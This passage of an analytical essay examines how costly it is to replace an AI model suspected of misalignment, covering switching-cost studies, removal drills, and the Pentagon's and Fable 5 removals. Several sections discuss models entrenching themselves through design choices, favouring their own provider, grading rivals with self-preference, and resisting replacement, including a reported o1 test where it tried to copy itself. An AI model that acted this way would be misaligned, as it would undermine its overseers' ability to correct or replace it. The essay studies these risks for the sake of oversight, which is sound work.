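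Better storage can make memory portable. *MIGRO* (2026) describes a memory system whose developers moved its contents from a Qwen model to a Mistral model and then to a Google model. The receiving models did nearly as well as they would have with memory rebuilt from scratch, and each transfer saved 740 model runs. Most agents lack such a system. In current systems, the rules for saving and retrieving memories belong to one agent or harness, and *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) points out that developers have to rewrite them when they move the agent.

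Moving a long conversation to another provider also means losing the old provider's cache. In *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of this loss by sending the same history to a DeepSeek model that had already cached it and to a Qwen model that had never received it, 20 times at each of three lengths. They put a unique marker in every sentence so that Qwen's provider could not reuse text from an earlier round.

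| Length of history | Moving to Qwen, compared with continuing on DeepSeek's cache | Moving to Qwen, compared with sending the history afresh to DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 1,225% more | 46.8% less |
| 100,000 tokens | 2,412% more | 44.3% less |
| 200,000 tokens | 2,529% more | 44.2% less |

Moving thus cost 12 to 25 times as much as staying. At 100,000 tokens, Qwen's full price per token was about 20 times DeepSeek's price for cached text, and Qwen's software split the same text into 1.38 times as many tokens. Together, these differences made the history about 28 times as expensive on Qwen. The ratio for the whole request was lower, about 25, because DeepSeek also charged its full rate for the new question and the answer.

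The researchers treat this premium as the value of the cache. As the last column shows, if DeepSeek had lost its cache, staying would have cost the customer more than leaving. Neither provider charged for the move itself, but a customer who left gave up DeepSeek's large discount on cached text.

On the day of the move, losing a discount affects the customer's budget in the same way as a penalty. But the customer loses the discount for only one request, because the new provider then has its own cache. The comparison in the last column also depends on this pair of providers, because Qwen's list price was lower than DeepSeek's. A customer who moved to a more expensive provider could lose the discount and also pay a higher list price.

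Having the new model read past conversations also costs little. At Qwen's list price, reading a 200,000-token history costs about 3 US cents. A company that moved a million such conversations at once would pay about $30,000, and few companies have that many open.

### Whether switching is getting cheaper

Standard request formats and tool connections have made the first steps of a switch easier, and AI coding agents can now do much of the code rewriting. Published measurements of AI-assisted migration mostly concern ordinary software, but switching models also requires engineers to adapt many programs to a new component without breaking them. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (2025) describes 39 migrations that three developers carried out over twelve months. A language model generated 74% of the code changes, and the developers estimated that they spent half as much time as on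 earlier manual migrations.

Bloomberg's engineers ran a larger campaign and found that writing the changes was easier than getting them accepted. *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proposed 2,333 changes in two migrations. At least two months after each proposal, the teams that owned the programs had accepted 729. Most of the rest had received no decision, because the owners still had to review, test and deploy each change.

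In one of the two migrations, the system could compile each program and run its tests before proposing changes, and the owners accepted 34% of its proposals. In the other, many faults appeared only once the program was in use, and the owners accepted 10.5%. Neither migration had a deadline, so a company that urgently needed to remove a model would get faster answers from its staff. Still, replacing an AI model resembles the second migration, since Lindy's first candidate also passed its tests and then failed in use. AI agents can reduce the work of rewriting prompts and code much further without significantly shortening the weeks of monitoring that follow.

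Switching costs rise when agents have memory and long workflows. Taboga lists what ties users to their current provider, including accumulated conversations, the permissions and credentials that let an agent reach a company's tools, and test suites fitted to one model's behavior. VentureBeat's *Claude's next enterprise battle is not models, it's the agent control plane* contrasts the model, which a company can in theory swap fairly easily, with the runtime, the software that keeps an agent running from step to step. Kim's line counts fit this, since tool-using applications needed about ten times as much new code as prompt-only ones. The rise in switching costs that a16z's survey reported fits it too.

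The closed models of the four largest American laboratories fell from 62% of OpenRouter's traffic in one week of January 2026 to 23% in one week of July, and Taboga concludes that switching costs slow users down but don't keep them permanently. But traffic to those same models nearly tripled over the six months, from 4.6 to 13.2 trillion tokens a week. Much of the fall in their share must therefore come from new work that went to other models, and starting new work elsewhere costs far less than moving existing work.

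The evidence so far suggests that the difference in switching costs between the two kinds of application is growing. A chatbot or a document classifier that only sends prompts is cheaper to move than it was two years ago. An agent with a year of notes, dozens of connected tools and staff who rely on the way it behaves is expensive to move, and the cost of moving it grows with use unless someone keeps the raw records and regularly tests a replacement.

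### When replacing a suspect model pays

Suppose a firm suspects that the model in one of its applications is misaligned, and a sound replacement is available. Switching would cost $90,000: $40,000 for engineering, $20,000 for testing, and an expected $30,000 in losses from poorer work during the change. Keeping the current model would cost the firm $5 million if it really is misaligned.

Let p be the probability that the model is misaligned, H the harm that the firm would bear, and C the cost of switching. Replacing the model pays when the expected harm exceeds the cost:

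pH > C, or p > C/H

Here C/H is 90,000/5,000,000, so the firm should switch once it puts the probability of misalignment above 1.8%.

If the firm would bear only a tenth of the harm and its customers or the public would bear the rest, H falls to $500,000 and the threshold rises to 18%. At a probability of 10%, the expected harm to everyone is $500,000 and the switch costs $90,000, so switching would save society $410,000 on average. But the firm's own expected loss is only $50,000, so it has no financial reason to switch and keeps the model, even though a working substitute exists and the firm could afford it.

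A higher threshold also means that the firm needs much stronger evidence before it acts. Suppose it initially puts the chance of misalignment at 1%, and then a test gives a worrying result. To raise the firm's estimate to 1.8%, that result must be about 1.8 times as likely from a misaligned model as from a sound one, and to raise it to 18%, about 22 times as likely. Few tests for misalignment are that reliable, and a capable model that was trying to avoid being replaced would give the firm as little evidence as it could.

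The thresholds move in proportion to the cost:

| Case | Net cost of switching | Threshold if the firm bears all the harm | Threshold if it bears a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $90,000 | 1.8% | 18% |
| AI coding agents halve the engineering | $70,000 | 1.4% | 14% |
| The new model also saves $60,000 in fees | $30,000 | 0.6% | 6% |
| Memory and workflows triple the original cost | $270,000 | 5.4% | 54% |

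The third row is Lindy's situation on a small scale. If the replacement is much cheaper to run, a firm has both safety and financial reasons to switch, and it may drop a misaligned model without suspecting the misalignment. A replacement that costs more to run raises the threshold for switching.

If the switch cost more than $500,000, a firm that bore a tenth of the harm would keep the model even if it were certain the model was misaligned. A model can become entrenched in this way even in a market full of equally capable models. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) reaches a similar result with a formal model of AI suppliers and their customers. In that model, switching costs limit what a customer can do after monitoring reveals a fault, so suppliers have less reason to prevent faults.

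The firm can lower its threshold in advance by keeping raw records, storing memory in fixed fields and testing a second model before it needs one. Some of this spending comes early and may turn out to be unnecessary, so a firm that bears little of the harm will tend to skimp on it too. Making the firm pay for more of the harm would give it more reason both to prepare and to switch. If the law made it bear half of the $5 million, its threshold would fall from 18% to 3.6%, even though the switch would cost the same.

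## Checking whether the system itself has raised the cost of replacing it

A model that writes an organisation's code, prompts, documentation and other agents can change the cost of replacing it, which the objection takes as given. In the firm's example, memory and workflows that tripled the switching cost also tripled the probability of misalignment needed to justify replacing the model. If the suspect model wrote those workflows, it helped to raise that threshold.

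To deliberately raise the cost of replacing it, a model would need influence over design choices, the same aim across separate sessions, and little risk that anyone would notice.

### Influence over design choices

Coding agents already make many design choices. Amplifying, which studies the tools these agents pick, collected 2,430 responses to open-ended requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In 12 of 20 categories, Claude Code tended to write its own solution instead of recommending an existing tool. An undocumented custom component can be hard for a newcomer to take over. Popular tools are easier to take over because rival models can work with them too. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that agents working on real projects mostly followed the usual practice for each programming language.

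Models also tend to choose certain providers' services. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, gave seven models 17,014 coding prompts. When the task was to work on existing code, the models replaced the service it used with another provider's in 2.0% of responses, without being asked. At that rate, an assistant that handled 50 independent requests of this kind would have a 64% chance of making at least one swap. In a follow-up study, 87% of participants did not notice the change. But the models mostly chose services from Google and Amazon, regardless of which company had built the model. DeepSeek-V2.5, for example, used Google's service in 98.6% of its speech-recognition programs, which does not make DeepSeek harder to replace.

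Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, separated a model's preference for its own provider's services from a preference for popular ones. They set 20 tasks for which several companies sell comparable services, and compared ten models from those companies with three from other companies. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google's services 18.8 percentage points more often than those three models did. The gap grew to 39.2 points when it worked as an agent building a ten-file project. All seven affiliated models tested as agents favoured their own provider's services to some degree, though two of the ten had leaned away from them when writing single pieces of code. The study included no Anthropic models.

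Early choices also tended to persist. Qwen 3.6 Plus rarely began a project with a service from its maker, Alibaba. When it did, Alibaba's services made up 77.8% of the choices in later files that had no technical need for them, though this figure comes from fewer than ten projects.

Such choices tie a customer to a cloud company more than to a model, since a rival's model can edit code that calls Google's storage service. Software that itself calls a language model ties the customer to a model more directly. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) asked 102 models to recommend an AI assistant. Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers, compared with 15% for other companies' models. An agent with that preference might well build its own provider's model into any new agent it wrote.

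### Consistency across sessions

A model usually doesn't remember earlier sessions, but its parameters stay the same, so it tends to repeat its choices. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues had ten models pick 20 story elements from a list of 200. A simple classifier identified the model from its picks alone 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. Preferences can change with the model version. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) cites a finding by Ong and Vikati that the libraries Claude Code recommended shifted when a release brought a new model, but not when only the surrounding tool changed.

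A steady preference can therefore push hundreds of sessions in one direction without any plan. Deliberately making the code hard for rivals to work with would take more coordination, because later sessions would have to know what earlier ones had done. The model could leave itself notes in the project, but people might read them. According to *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), people make almost nine in ten of the later changes to code that agents wrote. So people do look at the code, although Zhang and colleagues' participants show that they can still miss a lot.

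### Whether the work suits only its author

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, removed functions from real software projects and had an agent write replacements. The same agent then worked on a later problem twice, once starting from its own code and once from the original human code. Across four models and four sets of tasks, agents did worse on their own code in 12 of 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 points. Standard measures of complexity mostly did not explain the gap. The best predictors included small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors.

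In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent scored 5.6 points lower on average when it built on its own earlier changes, mainly because those changes had left some tests failing. The code itself was not much harder to maintain.

Both results are bad for the user, but they don't show entrenchment, because the agent that wrote the code also performed poorly on it. An entrenched model would work well with its own code while rivals did not, and neither study had a rival take over. An organisation can run that comparison itself. Suppose the incumbent succeeds on 74% of new tasks on code written by people and 70% on its own code, while a rival succeeds on 72% and 60%. Working on the incumbent's code lowers the incumbent's success rate by 4 percentage points and the rival's by 12, so changing models carries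 an extra disadvantage of 8 points.

Prompts and conversations can also fit one model better than another. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that a prompt tuned for one model lowered other models' accuracy by 1.4% on average, but in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), prompts tuned for another model improved results in 31 of 49 pairings. Switching models partway through a conversation can reduce performance more. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports a loss of about 6 points when Gemini 3 continued a conversation that GPT-5-mini had begun. Researchers chose these pairings, so a poor fit is enough to explain the losses.

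### Letting the incumbent grade its rivals

A model that marks the comparison can also affect whether it is replaced. Marking hundreds of answers by hand is slow, so it is convenient to give the job to the model already in use. In the earlier comparison of 400 tasks, the candidate narrowly passed, because the upper limit on its loss was 4.8 points and the organisation would accept 5. If the grader wrongly failed the candidate on one task that both models had done correctly, that upper limit would rise to 5.1 points and the candidate would fail.

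In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that models favoured their own summaries, and that the better a model could recognise its own summaries, the more it favoured them. Later work found a much smaller effect. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, pointed out that a model that gets a question wrong often cannot tell which answer is right, so it may vote for its own bad answer by guessing. They swapped in another model's equally bad answer and measured the difference. On one test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own worse answers 39.1% of the vote on average, only 6.8 points more than it gave another model's. Across their reproductions of four earlier studies, uncertainty explained 89.6% of the measured bias, and about half the results lost statistical significance.

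The remaining self-preference varies by model. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, gave 20 models pairs of answers of about equal quality. Eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed no significant preference. Self-preference also varies by task. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) found that all four models it used to judge complaint handling favoured their own model family, while *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) found no sign that models were more optimistic about their own research ideas.

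Telling the grader who wrote an answer has a clearer effect. When Chae and colleagues labelled a selection "your own", all ten judges scored it about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale than when it was attributed to another language model, even if the label was false. When authorship was hidden, the judges' preference for their own selections disappeared after the researchers controlled for quality and excluded two judges that used two neighbouring scores for at least 81% of their ratings.

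Removing the names may not stop a model from responding to its own style. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku preferred its own code to DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time, while two other judges preferred Claude's code about 64% of the time. Much of the difference came from a preference for code that contained written explanations, and no significant preference remained after the researchers standardised the code's appearance.

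### Adaptation, bias or intent

If every rival model does badly on an organisation's software, the cause may be ordinary adaptation. Engineers keep whatever works with the model they have, so the software comes to fit it, as Tursio's prompts came to fit GPT-4-32k. The cause may also be a bias that the model picked up in training, or the model may have deliberately chosen designs that would make it harder to replace.

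The finished code could look the same whether adaptation, bias or intent produced it, but the right response differs. Adaptation and bias raise C, the cost of switching. Evidence of intent also raises p, the probability that the model is misaligned, probably by enough to justify replacing it despite the higher cost.

Adaptation should happen with any model that held the job, grow with time in use, and affect the parts that people wrote. A trained bias should be present from the first session and also affect choices unrelated to replacement. Parikh traced one such bias through the training of three open models. The stage where a model learns which of two answers is better shifted their brand preferences by 11 to 24 points and led one model to choose pesto over ketchup, although the training examples barely mentioned the brands.

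If a model intentionally makes its work hard for other models to take over, it should do so more when it believes it may be replaced. To test this, researchers could give a coding agent the same project many times and vary one sentence in its instructions. The sentence would say either that the company may soon replace the model or that something unrelated will change, such as the company's office. A rival model and a new instance of the original model would then each continue the projects without knowing which sentence the first agent had seen. If the rival did worse on projects from the runs with the replacement warning, and the original model did not, that would be strong evidence of intent. Detecting a fall in the rival's success rate from 60% to 55% would take about 1,500 projects in each group, which a well-funded laboratory could run.

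No published experiment appears to have run this test on code, prompts or documentation. The nearest one, *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026), tested the advice models give about replacing a system. It gave 23 models 1,000 scenarios, each with the benchmark scores of an old system and a slightly better replacement. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the old system and once as the replacement. The measure was how often a model recommended keeping the old system in the first role but switching in the second. Thirteen models did this more than 40% of the time. Grok 4 Fast did it 77.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did it 3.5% of the time.

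The researchers also varied the instructions for two versions of one model, Qwen3-30B:

| Added to the instructions | Reversals, standard version | Reversals, reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| A competitor will answer too | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
| Accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

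Mentioning a competitor raised the rate slightly, as we would expect if the models were trying to survive. But the reasoning version's rate varied by about 15 points between identical runs, so only the last row clearly differs from its baseline. A model could also score high without any aim of surviving, by arguing for whichever side its instructions assigned. A neutral judge tended to agree with the models' answers in the replacement role, so most of the inconsistency came from their answers as the old system. Simple role-play therefore explains the results less completely, but this doesn't establish a motive, and the researchers don't claim one.

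AI systems have resisted replacement in cruder ways in staged tests. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) describes a 2024 evaluation in which OpenAI's o1, after receiving a strong goal and reading that it would soon be replaced, tried to copy itself and interfere with its replacement in about 2% of runs. A system gradually making itself harder to replace would be more difficult to detect than one copying itself, because it would make many small choices that each looked reasonable instead of taking a single action that leaves a trace.

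### What a rival can undo

Defenders of the objection can reasonably reply that a rival model can read the incumbent's work, point out what is needlessly complicated and rewrite it. Easy switching helps the rival's provider win customers, which is one reason for Anthropic to accept requests in OpenAI's format. A model whose code keeps causing problems should also lose users to more reliable rivals.

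Review by a rival model can work well. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 116 programming problems. GPT-5.5 solved 71.6% of them alone and 89.7% after Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed and corrected its drafts. Much of that gain came from having any review at all, since GPT-5.5 reached 84.5% by reviewing its own drafts. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, Claude's success rate fell from 91.4% to 82.8%, because GPT-5.5 fixed three programs and broke 13. A weaker rival may therefore do harm, at least when, as in this study, it can't run the code. These were also short contest problems, and untangling years of connected software is a bigger job.

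The market part of the reply depends on someone making a comparison. A firm that has only ever used one agent may blame slow progress on the project's difficulty. Even a firm that compares several may see little difference, since three of the four models Patel and colleagues tested tended to leave code that was harder to build on. Some users, such as armed forces with classified software, may be unable to show their work to a rival. And if the incumbent picks the tasks, runs the trial and marks the answers, the organisation learns little from the comparison.

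### Limiting the incumbent's influence

The most useful precaution is to keep a description of what the software must do, and matching tests, neither written by the incumbent. A rival can then replace a tangled component without understanding it, because the tests show whether the new one works. If the incumbent wrote the tests, a replacement may have to reproduce the incumbent's quirks to pass them. Running all the old tests after every change would also catch the main problem that Pan and colleagues found.

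People should choose outside services themselves and name them in the instructions. Zhang and colleagues found that telling models to keep the existing service cut unrequested swaps by 19.9 points on average, in a sample that included many prompts known to trigger them. Just listing the alternatives is less reliable. In Catal and colleagues' agent tests, it reduced Amazon Nova Pro's preference for its own side from 51.0 to 10.6 points but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 13.1 to 19.6.

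An organisation should have another provider's model regularly review some of the AI system's work. In Xiang and colleagues' test, Claude's review raised the cost of a GPT-5.5 solution from 19 to 44 cents, so the organisation may prefer to review only a sample, plus any change that adds a dependency or alters how components connect. It should also have the other model complete a few real tasks each month on code the current system wrote. If the other model's results get worse while the current system's hold steady, the current system is becoming harder to replace, and the organisation can act before it knows the cause.

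The incumbent model should not help decide whether it is replaced. Even a model that doesn't favour itself can judge badly. In Migliarini and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by almost any challenger, including some with lower published scores. The organisation should use tests and human reviewers to settle as many of the results as possible. For the rest, it can use judge models from providers with no model in the comparison, hide who wrote each answer and standardise the formatting. Asking the judges for separate verdicts on accuracy, clarity and other qualities also helps. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average in Yang and colleagues' study.

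## Rehearsing a removal, and what real removals showed

An estimate of switching costs leaves out whatever the staff have forgotten or never knew about. An organisation can find those gaps with a removal drill, in which it temporarily blocks an AI system and records what happens to the work. In 2026 the US government forced two unrehearsed removals of Anthropic's models, and both suggest what a drill should look for.

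### Running a drill

The insurer from the earlier example would first choose what to block. The safest start is a single model version, which tests whether its software can fall back on another model from the same provider. If it blocks the whole model family, it also loses the small, cheap models that may be sorting its mail in the background. Blocking the provider cuts off stored files and conversations, the coding agent its engineers use, and any product from another company that depends on that provider.

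The insurer then blocks the old model at its gateway for a random 5% of new claims. These claims are handled without the old model from start to finish, and the other 95% serve as a comparison. The insurer also decides in advance what would end the drill early, such as a wrongly refused claim above a certain value. The model under test should have no part in planning or evaluating the drill.

The clock starts when the block takes effect, even if nobody notices for an hour. The insurer records when claims start moving again, and also when the quality of decisions returns to a level it can accept, which may be weeks later. Suppose it normally handles 1,000 claims a day and gets 900 right. Scaled up to all its claims, the drill might produce these results:

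| Stage | Days | Claims handled correctly per day | Shortfall over the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff work by hand | 1 | 300 | 600 |
| Spare model with the old prompts | 9 | 800 | 900 |
| Spare model with rewritten prompts | 20 | 870 | 600 |

A drill that measured only the length of the outage would miss most of the damage. The service was back after one day, but that day accounts for only 600 of the 2,100 claims lost in the month. If the spare model then settles at 885 correct claims a day, the remaining gap of 15 a day adds up to another 5,475 lost claims a year.

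At 5% of traffic, the insurer loses about 105 claims in the drill. It keeps the rewritten prompts and the working connection, so in a real removal it could start at the third stage and lose about 750 claims in the first month instead of 2,100. The spare model handles 1,000 claims over the last 20 days of the drill, which is enough for the insurer to measure the 3-point drop in accuracy to within about 2 points either way.

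But a partial drill makes the organisation look better prepared than it is, because staff who get stuck can ask colleagues who still have the old model, and the spare model receives few requests. The insurer should therefore repeat the drill with the whole provider cut off for all traffic, first for an hour and later for a full working day. At least one of these drills should be unannounced and outside office hours.

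In the full drill, the insurer should suspend its access keys as well as change the gateway's settings, because some programs may call the provider directly. Any program that stops working should be added to the list of dependencies. The engineers should also make their repairs without the provider's coding agent, since in a real removal they would lose it just when they had the most code to rewrite.

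### The Pentagon's phase-out of Claude

Anthropic cleared the Pentagon's security reviews for classified networks in late 2024, before any other AI company. Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on those networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Anthropic insisted on contract terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand its work over to another provider, according to Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). The company was formally designated a supply-chain risk in early March.

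The Pentagon thus had to remove a whole provider. It had six months' notice but no other model running on its classified networks. OpenAI announced a deal to supply one within hours of the blacklisting, but the department still had to install it, approve it and connect it to existing software. The military was still using Anthropic's products in wartime operations in Iran after calling the company a risk to national security. In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start replacing them, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

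A Reuters report in Air Force Times that month described the early losses. Staff went back from Claude to Microsoft Excel for some searches of large datasets. Developers faced losing Claude Code and the agents they had made to sift data. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which supplies intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, relied on prompts and workflows built with Claude Code. Palantir therefore had to install another model and rebuild parts of the software. Joe Saunders, the head of the government contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

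A person close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping the model itself was simple. But Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how people rely on machines, pointed to slow security reviews and said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months. She also worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's usual mistakes while its replacement made different ones. An organisation can measure that risk in a drill by planting errors typical of the new model and counting how many the staff catch.

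The whole removal took just over seven months, much less than Saunders had estimated for certification alone. On September 10 Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, said that about 90% of the workloads had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). In early October, more than a month after Hegseth's original deadline, the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Claude. Vincent calls the migration fast-tracked, so the department may have shortened its usual reviews, an option that an ordinary company under outside regulation might not have.

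Michael did not say whether his 90% was a share of systems, users or work. He also said that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", but the BBC's sources contradicted this. Maven is the best-documented case of software built around Claude, so an early move would suggest that even this kind of dependence can be ended quickly. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had an interest in making the move look easy.

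Nobody has published a measurement of how the change affected the quality of the work. In March an IT contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's models and found Grok far faster than both. Both accounts could be right, since all the companies released new models in between. The department could have settled the question by running the old and new models on the same tasks during the phase-out.

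Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home got as much done as four hours on government systems. The official was describing GenAI.mil, the department's portal for unclassified work, which had never offered Claude, so the twelvefold difference doesn't measure the loss from removing Claude. The official blamed the portal's lack of agents and of connections to email and other software. If that is right, a better model in the same portal would recover only part of the lost time.

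GenAI.mil also shows how long a promised backup model can take to arrive. The portal opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials said ChatGPT and Grok would follow soon. They arrived on August 31, 2026, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). For almost nine months, the portal had only one vendor, even if a plan listed several.

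### Why staff delayed

Some of the Pentagon's delay was deliberate. A technologist there told Reuters that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create workflows. The chief information officer of a federal agency also planned to delay replacing it, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline.

That bet was reasonable for someone who had to pay for the move. Suppose a team would spend $200,000 on migration and sees a 40% chance that the order will lapse first. By waiting, it saves $80,000 on average. If the order stands, a late start adds some cost R for rushed work, with a probability of 60%. Waiting pays as long as

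0.4 × $200,000 > 0.6 × R

which holds for any R below about $133,000. The chance of a reversal was real, too. In late August a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic were illegal. The company remained blacklisted under a second law, and an appeals court upheld that on September 25, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

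An organisation that suspends an AI system over suspected misalignment will face the same problem if it says the system may return after a fix. It can make waiting less attractive by cutting off a fifth of the traffic each month, so that teams that delay lose some access long before the final date. It should also forbid new workflows on the old system from the first day, because they add to the work of leaving it, as happened when Pentagon staff kept building with Claude during the phase-out.

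Some contractors moved much faster. Within days of the ban, an investor at J2 Ventures said that ten of the firm's companies had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it (Capital Brief, *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*). Most of the firm's companies work on large defence contracts, so they interpreted the ban strictly. They stopped using Claude before a substitute was fully in place, because losing those contracts would have been worse for them than a period without it. The companies were small, and the investor did not say how much of their work had depended on Claude.

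The Pentagon case is encouraging evidence for the objection if a removal can take months, but poor evidence if it must happen within days. The Pentagon had relied on a single model on its classified networks, which Michael called a mistake, and it did get rid of that model. But a seven-month delay reduces the harm that a removal prevents. In the earlier example, the firm's threshold for switching was a 1.8% chance of misalignment. If the harm built up evenly over a year and the removal took seven months, switching would prevent only five-twelfths of that harm, and the threshold would rise to 4.3%.

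The Pentagon could also wait because its complaint was about the limits Anthropic placed on the use of Claude, and continuing to use Claude during the phase-out did not make that complaint worse. Someone who believed that a model was sabotaging its work would have had a stronger reason to fall back on Excel everywhere at once. We can't tell from this case how much the military would have lost by doing so.

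### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards that was available only to selected defenders against cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals from both models at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12. The government had learned of a technique for getting around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. An order aimed at some users can therefore cut off the rest too.

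Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute. The script got a normal reply just before 6:58 pm Pacific time and an error a minute later. The error came four hours and 38 minutes after the government's order arrived, when it was almost four in the morning in Paris and late on Saturday morning in Tokyo. A company whose engineers were asleep needed software that could switch models automatically.

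The error message included instructions to switch to Claude Opus 4.8, which a person could follow in seconds but a program could follow only if someone had prepared it to do so. The message also carried code 404, which usually means that the requested item doesn't exist. A gateway that changes models only when a provider is overloaded or offline might treat this as a programming mistake and pass the error on to the user. A drill that only slows the provider down would not uncover this problem, so the insurer should also test what happens when a model's name stops working.

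All of Anthropic's other models stayed available. Customers could keep their contract, stored files and request format, and only had to switch to an older model. The research firm Gartner judged that the immediate impact on organisations was limited because Fable 5 had been available for just three days. Few companies could have built much around it in that time. Claude had been on the Pentagon's classified networks for more than a year when the order to remove it came. Together, the two cases fit the idea that the difficulty of removing a model depends heavily on how long people have had to build on it.

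European and Asian businesses could fall back on Opus 4.8, as American ones could, so McCann's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026) overstates the damage when it describes them as locked out of their AI infrastructure for 19 days with no recourse. There is little evidence of what customers did. In LeadDev's *AI models can disappear overnight* (2026), people in the industry recommended keeping prompts, memory, permissions and tests outside the model. One of them said teams were switching models more often, but he runs a company built on open-source models and gave no figures.

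Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on July 1, the day after the government lifted its controls. Customers who used the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait longer. Anthropic had also added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. According to Anthropic, it blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests went to the older Opus 4.8, so a company that returned to Fable 5 could receive some answers from a different model and needed to repeat its tests, even though the name was the same.

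The speed of the shutdown supports the objection. A provider withdrew its most capable public model worldwide in one evening, and no customer could stop it. But customers had had little time to come to depend on the model. If the government had acted after a year, some would have had agents, notes and trained staff that depended on Fable 5, and Opus 4.8 might no longer have been able to do the work they had given Fable 5.

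### When users want the old model back

People can quickly come to expect a model, as Anthropic's users did with Fable 5. After the suspension, Anthropic planned to include the model in subscriptions only until July 7 and then charge for it separately. Users objected, and Anthropic extended their access to July 12, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026). From July 20 it included the model in its more expensive plans, for up to half of their usage limits. Willison (2026) thinks competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the original plan untenable, because people would not pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without Anthropic's best model.

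If he is right, interchangeability made the model harder to withdraw, because Anthropic's customers could leave for a rival and Anthropic therefore had a commercial reason to keep offering what they wanted. A provider that wanted to withdraw a popular model over a suspected fault would face the same pressure unless its rivals withdrew theirs too.

OpenAI had met a different kind of resistance in August 2025, when it released GPT-5 and removed the previous standard model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. The new model was more capable, but many users had grown attached to GPT-4o's warmer manner and protested. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, when by its own count only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

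Judged by benchmarks, GPT-5 would have been a full substitute, and for most people it evidently was. The protest worked because a minority cared a great deal and OpenAI lost little by giving in. Six months later most of that minority had moved on or lost interest, and the company could remove the old model for good. Gradual withdrawal may therefore overcome attachment more easily, but an organisation that fears its model is dangerous can't wait half a year for users to lose interest. It can prepare by including users in its drills, so that they have already worked with the substitute when the old model is removed.

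### If the system resisted

No AI system tried to prevent its own removal in these cases. Staff, security reviews, courts and customers caused all the known delays. Anthropic controlled the machines that ran Fable 5, and nothing suggests that the model influenced the shutdown.

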